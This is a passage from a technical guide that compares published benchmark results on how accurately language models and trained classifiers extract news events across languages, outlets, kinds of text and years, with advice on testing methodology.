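| Spanish | 33.0 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 55.0 | 87.0 |
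| Hebrew | 40.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 50.9 | 75.9 |
| Ukrainian | 40.4 | 75.6 | 68.8 | 57.6 | 80.2 |
| Portuguese | 42.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| Somali | 49.4 | 80.4 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 70.9 |
| Persian | 63.2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 66.8 | 91.4 |
| Turkish | 66.0 | 84.8 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 96.0 |
| Nepali | 77.0 | 77.4 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 89.3 |
| Dutch | 82.4 | 90.1 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 95.4 |
| Indonesian | 86.0 | 78.0 | 74.2 | 76.4 | 92.8 |
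| German | 86.2 | 88.8 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| Chinese | 89.4 | 85.0 | 46.4 | 66.8 | 96.6 |
| Italian | 91.6 | 89.0 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 97.6 |
| Japanese | 98.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 98.2 |
| Korean | 98.8 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 51.2 | 99.6 |

GPT-4o scored only 72.2 in English, though it was presumably trained on more English than any other language, probably because the English articles report a much wider range of events. Semnani and colleagues measure this range with the Hill number, the effective number of event types, which would be 11 if the articles were spread evenly over eleven types. It is 10.8 for the English test articles, 2.0 for the Dutch and 1.2 for the Korean. The model constantly has to choose between similar types in English, while about four in five Dutch articles have the same answer.

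The same thing happens outside news. *Human Values in a Single Sentence (2026)* reports a macro F1 of 0.254 on sentences originally written in English and 0.320 on sentences machine-translated into English. The translated sentences scored higher because more of them expressed any of the values the classifier was meant to detect (54.4%, compared with 28.3% of the original English sentences), not because translation had made them easier.

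Most of the variation in GPT-4o's event detection scores between languages follows the mix of event types in the articles. Across the 20 languages, its score correlates at about 0.85 with the score from always giving the most common type. In the first six languages in the table, where no single type covers more than a third of the articles, GPT-4o's spread is only 5.2 points, which is about what chance would typically produce across six random samples of 500 articles. For GPT-4o mini and Llama, the spread over the same six languages is 17.2 points, because both do badly in Burmese. Llama's score of 24.0 in Somali also looks like a real failure to read the language, since it scored at least 45 in Arabic, French and Russian, where the articles report a wider range of events.

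The Korean and Japanese scores are very weak evidence of how well the models handle either language. Only about 6 of the 500 Korean test articles and 4 of the 272 Japanese ones report anything other than a peaceful protest. After training on LEMONADE, Aya Expanse scored 99.6 in Korean, but a program that labelled every article a peaceful protest would have scored 98.8. GPT-4o got about 72 Korean articles wrong, and at least 66 of those were peaceful protests that it labelled as something else. It also scored below the baseline of always choosing the most common event type in Italian, Indonesian and Chinese. Unlike a trained model, a zero-shot model has no examples from which to learn that almost everything in the sample is a peaceful protest. Six articles are far too few for the usual remedy of reweighting the scores to a common mix of event types.

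### Details and actors

GPT-4o's scores varied more across languages for the details of events than for their types. In the same six languages with varied events, its scores on extracting these details (argument extraction) ranged from 70.9 in Burmese and 73.1 in Arabic to 85.2 in English and 91.0 in Spanish, a spread of 20 points, compared with 5 for event types. Some of this spread comes from the articles or the scoring, since Aya Expanse, which had trained on articles in all these languages, also did worse in Burmese (76.3) and Arabic (81.4) than in English (88.9). But GPT-4o trailed Aya Expanse by 8.3 points in Arabic and 3.7 in English, so it seems to have had some extra trouble with Arabic.

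The best zero-shot system scored 56.4 at linking actors in Persian but 22.4 in Japanese. Yet Japanese was GPT-4o's best language for the other details, at 94.4. A score for extracting what happened is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a system identifies who did it, even in the same language.

None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of language from that of subject matter, because Burmese articles are mostly about Myanmar and Ukrainian ones mostly about a war. The MultiMUC dataset comes closer because it covers the same events in every language. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice (2026)* describes it as 1,700 English news articles about political violence, with parallel versions in Arabic, Persian, Korean, Russian and Chinese. However, the original collection dates from 1992 and has only six event types.

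### Training on English alone

A team may have plenty of labelled English articles but none in its other languages. LEMONADE shows fairly clearly that training on English alone can make a model worse in those languages. In the end-to-end test, it lowered Aya Expanse's score by 14.4 points over all 20 languages but hardly at all in English, so a team that tested only in English would not have noticed the drop.

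Semnani and colleagues also trained the model on random samples of the full training set. The results mostly rule out the smaller size of the English set, about a fifth of the full one, as the reason for the difference.

| Training articles | All languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| All 21,416 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| English only (4,593) | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Random 10% of all languages | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| Random 5% of all languages | 65.5 | 59.2 |
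| Random 1% of all languages | 57.9 | 48.9 |

Models trained on a random 5% of the full set, roughly a thousand articles, did slightly better across all languages than models trained on more than four times as many English articles. Language may not explain the whole difference, however. A model trained on Turkish articles also learns which groups are active in Turkey and how common protests are there, and these models depended heavily on actors that appeared in their training data.

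GPT-4o had no training on the dataset, but in three languages it beat every trained model at event detection. It scored 80.4 in Somali against 74.6 for the best trained model, 71.4 against 69.2 in Burmese, and 76.2 against 75.9 in Hebrew. Only the Somali lead is sizeable, since the Burmese one amounts to eleven articles out of 500 and the Hebrew one to a single article.

Scarce training examples are part of the explanation, since Hebrew had 177 and Somali 251. But Burmese had 932, more than Italian, and the trained models scored about 98 in Japanese with only 175, though that was because nearly every Japanese answer was the same. The bigger problem was probably that the trained models were small and most had been trained on very little Burmese or Somali text beforehand. A model can learn the categories from a few hundred labelled articles, but not a language. XLM-RRM was the best trained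 model in both languages. It is the smallest of them, but the only one whose developers had included Burmese and Somali in its original training text.

### Does it help if the languages are similar?

Before models could follow written instructions well, the standard approach was to train a multilingual model on labelled text in one language and run it on another. *Event Extraction in Basque* (Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues, 2024) examines which language is best to train on. The study is now mainly of historical interest to people who use a large model zero-shot, but it still matters to teams that train small models.

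They used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2019, and trained it separately on Wikipedia passages in eight languages, with the same number of labels in each. They then tested it on Basque, which has no known relatives. Training on Polish worked best for finding the words that signal an event, with an F1 of 46.4, compared with 43.7 for Spanish and only 5.7 for Japanese. They had expected Spanish to work best because Basque has been in contact with Spanish for as long as Spanish has existed. For finding an event's participants, Korean (15.0) and Turkish (14.8) scored slightly higher than English (13.9), though these differences are within the noise.

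Zubillaga and colleagues then ran all 72 pairings of the nine languages and fitted a regression:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢ fᵢ

Here s is the F1 score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each target language. Each fᵢ is 1 if the two languages share a feature, such as an alphabet, and 0 if they don't, and wᵢ estimates how much sharing that feature helps. For finding names and event words, a shared script helped most, followed by a similar way of building words. This is plausible because languages that share a script share many of the word fragments the model works with. For finding participants, word order mattered most. In English the attacker usually comes before the verb and the victim after it, while in Korean, Turkish and usually Basque, both come before the verb. A model that had learned from English to label whatever follows the verb as the victim would make mistakes in those languages.

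The benefit of multilingual training seems to come from examples in the target language, and other foreign languages seem to be a poor substitute. In LEMONADE, a multilingual mixture that included articles in the test languages worked much better than English training data. Zubillaga and colleagues tested on Basque, using a mixture of eight languages that did not include it. When they used eight times as many English labels, to match the number in the mixture, the English-trained model found participants in Basque text much better than the model trained on the mixture.

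A language's script seems to have little effect on GPT-4o's event-type scores. Its scores in Arabic and Burmese, which use non-Latin scripts, are within two points of its scores in English and French.

### Reading the original or translating it first

A team with an English extractor can give it the original article or a machine translation. Translation used to be the safer choice, and it still can be, depending on the model and the language.

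Translating text first helps most with weak models and with languages that have little written text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence (2026)*, translation into English raised a Llama model's accuracy on Greek claims from 24.7% to 64.2%. Its accuracy on Romanian claims rose from 17.9% to 50.5%, still far below the 80% it reached on claims in English. A Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained only 8 points in Romanian and 4 in Greek. In *BYOL (2026)*, GPT-5's results on exam questions in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, improved by 11.5% when the questions first went through a purpose-built translator. The language models were much worse than the purpose-built system at translating Inuktitut, so having the extractor do its own translation would probably have lost much of the benefit.

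For stronger models and bigger languages, it hardly matters on average whether the model reads the original text or a translation. *SWARM (2026)*, a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, includes documents in eight languages besides English. Translating them changed F1 by at most 0.02. The open models gained slightly from translation, and the two closed models didn't gain.

These three studies cover judging claims, answering questions and classifying documents. Extraction is more vulnerable to small translation errors because a single word can determine a field's value. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports (2026)* compared Dutch hospital reports with English translations by Llama 3.1. Raters judged 94% of the translations good, and extraction was equally accurate in both languages for most fields. But accuracy on one kind of lesion fell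 from 66% to 37% because of how the model translated its name. Telling the model to write "splinter infarct" brought accuracy back to 65%. A news project could have the same problem if a translator turned the Marovian word for a sit-in into "occupation" and the extractor then recorded a seizure of territory. A short glossary of the codebook's key terms is a simple precaution.

Translation can remove information that the original language conveys through grammar. *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights (2025)* found that two small models identified patients' sex less accurately after translation from Polish into English. Polish past-tense verbs, unlike English ones, show whether the subject is male or female. This loss would matter for a conflict dataset like LEMONADE, which has a field for whether attackers targeted women.

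Reading the original text can cause a scoring problem instead. Bongard, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spatially Grounded and Multilingual Event Relation Extraction*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B extract events and their causes from 18 Ukrainian, Chinese and German articles. The model answered in each article's language, but the reference labels were in English. A second program matched the two by similarity of meaning, and F1 was only 0.55 for events and 0.68 for places. Both the extraction and the matching caused errors, but the exact split is unknown. For matched events, the extracted links between events and places were much more reliable. Asking for normalised values avoids most of this problem.

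For a strong model and a widely written language, a sensible default is to use the original article rather than a translation. For a small model, or a language with little text online, a dedicated translator is worth testing on the same labelled sample.

### The language of the instructions

People often assume that a model does better when the prompt is in the same language as the article. A tester should check this by translating only the prompt and leaving the articles unchanged. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP (2025)* describes a careful version of this test on Russian and Ukrainian posts. Professionals translated a finished English prompt, and native speakers checked that it still described the same task. The researchers also wrote versions in Chinese, Lingala and Burmese, which serve as a control. If a Lingala prompt changes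 the answers as much as a Ukrainian one does, the change doesn't come from matching the language.

The best evidence on extraction from news comes from Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2026), in *The Brittle Compass*. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 to read sentences from Slovak news and extract the places migrants left and the places they went to. Average F1 was 0.792 with English prompts and 0.810 with Slovak ones, a gain of 0.017 when calculated before rounding (95% interval 0.003 to 0.033). On two classification tasks from the same project, prompt language made no clear difference.

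The interval understates the uncertainty in even this small gain. Harvan and colleagues averaged over 27 combinations of model and prompting method and calculated the interval by resampling those combinations, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only about 165 test sentences. Slovak prompts did better in 18 of the 27 combinations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 11 points from a Slovak prompt when it answered directly without examples, and lost 6 when it reasoned first and had examples. A team using one model could easily see an effect in either direction.

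Other work, by contrast, supports using English prompts on text in other languages. *Tears or Cheers? (2026)* tested two open models on labelling emotions and found that English prompts worked better than prompts in the language of the text. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events (2025)* describes a system that finds coverage of disasters and attacks by asking English questions about Spanish and French articles, and reports that this works well without adjusting the system for each language.

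The prompt's content matters far more than its language. When Harvan and colleagues removed the task description, GPT-4o mini's macro F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.74, while GPT-4o's fell by only about 0.01. When they also removed the examples, both models scored below 0.4. English instructions also let a team maintain one codebook instead of twenty translations that may become inconsistent.

### Adding local examples

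There is only weak evidence that a few labelled examples in the target language close the accuracy gap between languages, though they take little effort to produce. *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Vasile, Apostol and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on English and Romanian sentences. The model had to name the relation, such as cause and effect, between two marked words. The examples in the prompt were always in the same language as the test sentence.

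| Setting | English macro F1 | Romanian macro F1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.655 | 0.622 | 3.3 |
| 1 example | 0.642 | 0.616 | 2.6 |
| 3 examples | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.6 |
| 5 examples | 0.660 | 0.617 | 4.3 |
| Trained on 15,871 examples | 0.880 | 0.865 | 1.4 |

The gap varies with the number of examples, but there is no trend. Someone who tried only three examples might have concluded that they nearly close the gap, and someone who tried only five that they widen it.

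Examples help more when the model has to find the words itself. In English, one example raised the share of completely correct extractions from 32.4% to 37.1%, while the share with the right relation rose by only 1.7 points. Vasile and colleagues think the examples mostly show the model what format to use. That would fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that five examples improved every model on every field when the answers were spans of text. In the Slovak study, examples changed the location score by less than 4 points for seven of nine models with Slovak prompts. The big exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, whose score rose from 0.61 to 0.79.

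Training on thousands of examples made a much larger difference, and Vasile and colleagues did it without hand-labelled Romanian. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku translate 8,000 labelled English sentences, threw out translations with damaged markers, and trained on both languages. After the same training, XLM-RoBERTa-large, with 560 million parameters, reached 0.857 in Romanian, statistically indistinguishable from Gemma's 0.865. A team working with a fixed list of labels may therefore not need a large model.

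Claude Haiku translated both the training and test sentences into Romanian, so a model trained on them may do better on this test than on sentences by Romanian journalists. A check of 100 training sentences also found 26 that had a problem with a marked word, most often because Claude Haiku had left it in English. If the test sentences have similar faults, a model that gives the correct Romanian word will sometimes lose credit. This matters little when the model only has to name the relation, but it probably explains part of the 4.5-point gap that remained on full extraction after training.

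With a small budget, it is more reliable to label a few hundred real articles in the target language and test the model on them first. If the scores are bad, the team can add more and train on some of them. In LEMONADE, training on 214 articles in 20 languages brought Aya Expanse about level with GPT-4o.

### Has the spread narrowed since 2024?

The gap between languages has probably narrowed for strong models since LEMONADE, which tested models from 2024. No one appears to have published a re-run with models from late 2025 or 2026. The spread across languages was 61 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for GPT-4o, which suggests that better models have smaller language gaps. Much of GPT-4o's spread came from the mix of events rather than from language.

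Results from related tasks mostly agree. Gemma 4's zero-shot scores in English and Romanian differed by 3.3 points for naming relations and 3.9 for full extraction, though translation errors in the test set account for some of the 3.9-point gap. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages (2026)* tested GPT-5 on spotting sentences that need a source. The model's average F1 was 72.2 in eight languages with a lot of text online, 69.0 in five with a moderate amount and 67.3 in five with little.

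Some gaps in a newer model's scores come from errors in the test. Before Peter and colleagues corrected their maths test, models sometimes did worse in French than in Swahili, and they all tended to struggle in the same languages. When several unrelated models do badly in a language they ought to know well, the test is the first thing to check.

Weaker models still show large gaps between languages. *Towards Efficient Multimodal and Multilingual Opinion Extraction for STI (2026)* tested an off-the-shelf model, VL2, on extracting opinions as structured records. Its F1 was 36.8 in English, 14.7 in Spanish and 6.2 in Russian. A newer version, VL2.1, did about as well in English but scored 0.5 in Russian.

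The most worrying recent result is on the simplest task, finding names. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2025 the same guidelines that human annotators had used. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 0.497, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.741. They deliberately didn't tune the prompt for the models. Tuning it would probably raise the scores, as would using the much stronger models now available.

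The direction of the errors also depended on the language. In one set of English sentences, human annotators marked 682 names and GPT-5 mini marked 1,262. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than the humans did. An extractor with errors like these would make organisations seem more active in the English-language press than in the Korean press, even if the two reported the same events. F1 doesn't show this, because it can be equally low for a model that finds too much and one that finds too little. A test across languages should therefore report precision and recall separately for each language, along with how many items the model and the human annotators each found.

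## Testing on other outlets, countries and kinds of writing

An extractor can lose accuracy even when the language stays the same. English-language newspapers in Hong Kong and Delhi cover different parties, laws and streets, and novels and hospital notes put facts in different places than news reports do. Researchers have tested several changes of outlet, country or kind of writing, but most of the tests changed more than one thing at a time.

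### From Indian newspapers to Chinese ones

*Overview of CLEF 2019 Lab ProtestNews* (Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues, 2019) describes an early competition in which teams trained systems on English-language news from India, then ran them on other Indian articles and on English-language articles from China. One task was to decide whether an article reported a protest. Another was to extract details, such as the place, time, organiser and target, from short excerpts about a single protest. The systems are several generations older than today's language models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

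| Task | System | F1 in India | F1 in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about a protest? | LevelUp Research (best) | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Is it about a protest? | Organisers' baseline | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Extract the details | University of Bremen (best) | 0.604 | 0.532 |
| Extract the details | University of Groningen | 0.600 | 0.456 |

The organisers' baseline, a simple linear classifier, tied with the best system on Indian articles but scored 16 points lower on Chinese articles. The top three detail extractors scored within half a point of one another on Indian articles but nearly 8 points apart on Chinese ones. Someone choosing a system by its Indian score could not have told which would do better on Chinese news.

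The share of protest stories also differed between the two countries, at 22% of the Indian articles and only 5% of the Chinese ones, according to *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023). That difference alone can lower macro F1. Suppose a classifier finds 72% of protest articles and wrongly flags 7% of the others in both countries. Its macro F1 is 0.83 with the Indian mix and 0.71 with the Chinese mix, so 12 of the best system's 18 lost points could come from the mix alone. A more cautious classifier, which finds 65% and wrongly flags 4%, would also score 0.83 in India but lose only about 7 points in China. The real share depends on how the system did on each class. The baseline's 0.49 in China is about what a program would score by never labeling any article a protest story.

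The rarity of protests can't explain the fall in detail extraction, because every excerpt described a protest. But the Chinese test set had only 39 excerpts, compared with 80 from India. All five teams lost between 7 and 14 points on the Chinese set, though they all worked on the same excerpts, so a handful of hard ones would have lowered every score.

The newspapers also differed. The Indian articles came from four large dailies, including The Hindu and the Times of India. The Chinese ones came from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong. One of the Indian stories is about a demand to charge suspects under the Goonda Act, an Indian law. A classifier that had learned to associate names like this with protests would find few of them in the Chinese papers. *Event Coreference Resolution for Contentious Politics Events* (2022) explains that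 one team in Turkey, trained in the politics of each country, labelled the English articles from both, so differences between coders are a less likely cause.

### New sources in the same languages

The organisers repeated the competition in 2022 with more languages. For English, Portuguese and Spanish, they kept the previous year's training articles but added articles from a different news collection to the test sets (Hürriyetoğlu, Uca and colleagues, *Extended Multilingual Protest News Detection*, 2022). The four teams with scores on both the 2021 and the enlarged test sets all scored lower on the enlarged sets in all three languages, by an average of 2.5 points in English, 4.6 in Portuguese and 5.5 in Spanish. The enlarged sets still contained the old articles, so the drop on the new ones was probably bigger.

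This comes closer than the 2019 test to showing the effect of a new source, because the languages and the codebook stayed the same. But it isn't conclusive, since the teams may have entered different versions of their systems in the two rounds, the share of protest articles may have changed, and different people coded the new articles.

The systems did well by comparison in languages with no training articles. The best macro F1 was 84.1 in Turkish and 83.4 in Mandarin, compared with 82.5 in English and 75.0 in Spanish. In this competition, a new language was not obviously harder for the systems than a new source.

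### Clean articles and scraped web pages

Text scraped from news websites contains advertisements and links to other stories, which most research datasets leave out. *Closed-domain event extraction for hard news event monitoring*, a study in the journal PeerJ Computer Science, compares the two kinds of text. The study trained its models on DocEE, a dataset of cleaned-up articles from Wikipedia and from news organisations such as the BBC and the Guardian. Its new test set comes from the websites of 577 English-language outlets, mostly in the US, the UK and Australia, and includes 1,050 reports of urgent events such as earthquakes and armed conflicts. This table gives macro F1 on event types for four of the seven models.

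| Model | DocEE | Scraped pages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 94.7 | 90.4 | −4.3 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 93.8 | 83.7 | −10.1 |
| DeBERTa (base) | 91.7 | 93.2 | +1.5 |
| Linear classifier | 91.5 | 90.2 | −1.3 |

The best model on DocEE scored 4.3 points lower on the scraped pages. The ranking of the seven models also changed, with the smaller DeBERTa rising from sixth on DocEE to first on the scraped pages and the linear classifier rising from last to third.

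Scores fell much more for extracting the details of events than for identifying their types. The best model's score fell from 63.1 to 45.4 with credit for partly correct answers, and from 50.6 to 31.7 when answers had to match exactly. This makes sense because dozens of words in a report about a flood indicate that it is about a flood, while the number of dead may appear only once, next to an advertisement. A team that tests only event types on a new outlet could miss most of the drop in performance.

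The result for event types is probably too favourable. To find enough reports of urgent events, the researchers used a model trained on DocEE to choose which scraped articles to label, then kept only those that both coders assigned to the same type. Both steps favour articles that are easy to classify. Part of the fall in the details score may be due to the new coders marking the start and end of answers differently, although they practised on DocEE first.

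All the models in the study are small by current standards. The researchers left out GPT models because those models did poorly at extraction at the time, which is no longer a good reason. These gaps may therefore be a different size in the models most teams would use today. The study also can't show which outlets the models had trouble with, because it has only about two reports of urgent events per outlet.

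### Old newspapers and older books

HIPE-2026 was a competition on the narrower question of whether a text shows that a certain person was in a certain place. In *Overview of HIPE-2026*, Opitz, Ehrmann and colleagues (2026) give the results for 17 teams, most of which submitted up to three sets of answers, or runs. Systems had to give each pair of a person and a place two labels. The "at" label covers any time before the document's publication and can be true, probable or false. The "isAt" label is true only if the person was there within about a month before publication.

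Opitz, Raclé and colleagues (2026), in *CLEF HIPE-2026*, illustrate the labels "at" and "isAt" with a 1960 story from an American newspaper. Colonel Gruenwald, who commands the Myrtle Beach Air Force Base, gives a talk at a scout camp at Clear Pond. For Clear Pond, both labels are true. For the city of Myrtle Beach, "at" is only probable, because the colonel's link to the city is his job at the base, and "isAt" is false. The story also mentions the town of Conway, but nothing suggests that he went there, so both labels are false. In a pilot on 119 pairs, human agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 for "at" and from 0.4 to 0.9 for "isAt".

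The main test set had 638 pairs from 57 newspaper articles in German, English and French, published between 1800 and 1998. A surprise set had 480 pairs from 30 French texts from literature and history books of 1542 to 1797, including a passage from Rabelais's *Gargantua and Pantagruel*. The teams had only newspaper articles to train on, and GPT-4.1 had labelled most of them.

| Run | Newspapers ("at" and "isAt", three languages) | Surprise set ("at" only, French) |
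|---|---|---|
| Spinfo, run 1 | 0.748 | 0.691 |
| MaxFo-Ajie, run 1 | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| MaxFo-Ajie, run 3 | 0.654 | 0.816 |
| Organisers' small language model | 0.582 | 0.506 |
| Random guessing | 0.405 | 0.363 |

Spinfo had the highest score on the newspapers, 0.748, and MaxFo-Ajie had the highest on the surprise set, 0.816. The two scores measure different things, so the 6-point drop for Spinfo on the older texts and the 16-point rise for MaxFo-Ajie's third run can't be read as changes in accuracy. Both scores use macro recall, which gives each possible answer equal weight, but the newspaper score averages "at" and "isAt" over three languages, while the surprise score covers only "at" in French. Because "at" has three possible answers and "isAt" has two, the expected score from guessing is 0.42 on the newspapers and 0.33 on the surprise set.

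On "at" in French, Spinfo's winning run scored 0.679 in newspapers and 0.691 on the surprise set, so the move to much older books, with their old spelling, apparently didn't hurt its performance. Its overall score was higher in newspapers because it did so well on "isAt", with 0.832 in French.

The comparison is rough, however. The French newspapers contained only 19 pairs with the answer "probable", and those pairs determine a third of the score. Getting one more of them right would have raised Spinfo's newspaper score by 1.8 points, more than the difference between the two sets. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 10 points if the pairs are treated as independent, and the actual margin is wider because many pairs come from the same document.

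Newspaper scores were a good guide to which systems would do poorly on the surprise set. Across all 46 runs, including the two baselines, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.83, where 1 means the same order. Among the ten runs that did best on newspapers, it was about 0.1, partly because their scores were close together and the test sets were small. MaxFo-Ajie's third run was the weakest of its three on newspapers and the strongest on the surprise set. A run from another team, BIU_NLP, rose from 41st place to 6th. A team could reasonably use a newspaper test to rule out bad systems for a new kind of text, but it would need to test the good ones on that text to choose among them.

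One weak system, from the team FI-CODE, was a simple rule that used only the distance in the text between the person and the place. It beat random guessing by 7 points on newspapers but by only 1 point on the surprise set. UMUTeam's trained model evidently labelled every pair in the surprise set as false. Its accuracy was 60.4%, exactly the share of false pairs, which could be mistaken for a sign of learning without its macro recall of 0.333.

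It's hard to say why MaxFo-Ajie did so well on the books, because both its model and its method differed from Spinfo's. MaxFo-Ajie used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with labelled newspaper examples in the prompt, while Spinfo used an open model. GPT-5.5's training data may also have included Rabelais and a good deal of commentary on him, which would help the model identify who went where.

The results also depend on how fine-grained the labels are. When the organisers counted "probable" as true, the best newspaper score rose from 0.748 to 0.842 and the order of the teams below first place changed. A different system might therefore suit a project that needs only a yes or no.

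### News reports and hospital notes

The effect of a new kind of text can depend heavily on which fact the model extracts. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 combinations of six open models and seven prompt styles. The task was to find time expressions, such as "Monday", and event expressions, such as "announced", in single sentences from news reports and hospital notes.

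Averaged over all 42, F1 for time expressions was 0.78 on news and 0.82 on the notes. For events, it was 0.64 on news and 0.28 on the notes. Each model missed between 67% and 80% of the labelled events in the notes.

Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the notes' specialised vocabulary causes the drop. A difference in the labels probably matters at least as much. The most common labelled events in the news sentences are words like "said", "talks" and "killed". In the notes, they include "admission" and "discharge" but also "the floor", and in one sentence the labelled events are "alert", "unresponsive" and "the hospital". A model that leaves out "the hospital" has used the ordinary meaning of "event" rather than misread the note, and the prompts, which were the same for both kinds of text, did little to indicate any other meaning. Much of the drop therefore looks like concept shift.

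The examples included in prompts always came from news, and their effect fits this explanation. Here are the averages over the six models for two of the prompt styles.

| What to find | Prompt | F1 on news | F1 on hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time expressions | Instructions only | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Time expressions | News examples | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Events | Instructions only | 0.58 | 0.36 |
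| Events | News examples | 0.73 | 0.28 |

Time expressions mean much the same thing in hospital notes as in news, and news examples helped models extract them from both. For events, the examples raised the score by 14 points on news but lowered it by 7.5 on the notes, presumably because the models learned from them what counts as an event in news. Larger models didn't help with the notes either. Given only instructions, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters had a higher event F1 than one with 3 billion on news (0.79 versus 0.60) but a lower one on the notes (0.32 versus 0.44).

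Iqbal and colleagues also tested whether the configurations ranked the same on other text. The ranking mostly held when they altered the news sentences by substituting synonyms, adding typing errors or inventing names, and when they gave the models whole articles. It held less well for time expressions in the hospital notes. For events in the notes it partly reversed, and configurations that scored high on news tended to score low. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on news events, at 0.79, and almost the lowest on the notes, at 0.24. Mixtral, an older model, scored only 0.46 on news with instructions alone, but its 0.45 on the notes tied for the best of all 42 configurations.

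News projects have milder versions of this problem. A team that moves its protest extractor from daily papers to a human rights group's reports may find that the group's coders count arrests and threats as separate events. Before replacing the model, the team should put the new definition in the prompt and use examples from the new source there.

### What can differ between two publishers

In all of these tests, something else changed along with the publisher, such as the country, the period or the labels, so none of them isolates the effect of changing the publisher.

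The dataset from Sharma and colleagues could help to fill this gap. Its 1,000 test reports all come from English-language newspapers in India, with 460 from the Times of India, 246 from The Hindu and 204 from the Economic Times. Sharma and colleagues give only pooled scores, but anyone with the dataset could score the newspapers separately. For the Times of India and the Economic Times, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 8 percentage points if both scores were near 50%. The other four newspapers have only 90 reports in total, too few for a useful comparison. The Economic Times also concentrates on finance, so any comparison would need to account for differences in the events covered.

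Sharma and colleagues trained a small model on the Indian reports, tested it on 96 articles from American and British newspapers, and concluded that it generalised effectively. On exact matches, it beat an older rule-based program by 23 points at finding who was responsible for an event, but by less than a point at finding when it happened. There is no score for the same model on Indian reports, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy it lost outside India. Unfamiliar countries slow people down as well. The project's coders, who knew India, took an average of 44 seconds to mark the place and date in an Indian report and 69 seconds in a Mexican one.

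A better design compares publishers on the same events. In *BetweenTheLines*, Trajkov, Grobelnik and Mladenic Grobelnik took five news events, each covered by five to nine Slovene publishers. Language models listed the main claims about each event, then judged whether each publisher's article made them. Trajkov and colleagues counted the errors by event, and the error rate ranged from 0% to 7.6%. Counting them by publisher would come close to isolating the effect of the outlet.

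They also found that 33.0% of the model's judgements were wrong when it received all the articles in one prompt, compared with 4.7% when it judged one article at a time. Most of the errors with the single prompt were serious, such as attributing a claim to an article that didn't contain it. In such a comparison, an extractor should therefore process each outlet's article separately, or it may fill the gaps in one report with facts from another.

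A team can also look for publisher habits that might mislead its extractor, such as house style for dates. If a newspaper prints "yesterday" instead of "10 March", the extractor has to calculate the date from the publication date. If the website shows only when the page was last updated, the extractor will get that date wrong even if it interprets the text correctly.

Headlines leave out words and often use the present tense for things that have already happened. "Dockers march on port" reports a march, but "Dockers to march on port" announces one that may never take place. An extractor that gives the headline too much weight could record a planned event as one that happened, and it would make this mistake more often with papers that often preview the coming week.

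Article length probably matters more. In tests by Iqbal and colleagues, average F1 for events fell from 0.64 on single news sentences to 0.35 on whole articles, and for time expressions from 0.78 to 0.61. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because every test sentence contained at least one item to find, while whole articles include many sentences with none, where anything a model extracts is an error. Better models lost less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on time expressions.

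The order of the facts varies too. Sharma and colleagues found the main event within the first five sentences in 97% of the 74 Indian reports they checked, so they cut all their articles after the fifth sentence. That is sensible for daily news, but if a weekly magazine opens its report on a march with a portrait of a docker's family, the same cut could remove any mention of the march.

News agency stories often begin with the name of the city where the reporter filed the story, which an extractor may mistake for the place of the event. Newspapers also shorten agency stories, usually from the end. In the story from Ostrel, the correct event type depends on the last sentence, which is about injuries. If a regional paper cuts that sentence, its readers and the extractor both have less information for identifying the event type.

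The team can test each of these habits on articles it has already labelled by running the extractor with and without the headline, with and without the agency's opening line, and on the full text and the first five sentences. The events and the coders stay the same, so any change in the score beyond the model's normal variation comes from the edit. If an edit removes the answer, the reference label has to change too. Suppose leaving out the headline raises accuracy by 5 points on a tabloid and makes no difference on an agency's stories. The headlines then explain 5 points of the gap between the two, and the team can recover those points by not giving the tabloid's headlines to the model.

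## Testing on other years

A project that monitors the news always runs its extractor on articles newer than those in its test set. The language and publisher may stay the same, but the people, wars and wording in the news change. Time is easier to isolate than language or outlet, because a team can compare a newspaper with its own earlier issues.

### What changes with time

Several things change together, and each needs its own check.

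| What changes | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Names and organisations | A new federation replaces the Dockworkers' Union | Score familiar and unfamiliar names separately |
| Vocabulary | Reporters start calling a sit-in a "camp" | Look for new errors on familiar actors and event types |
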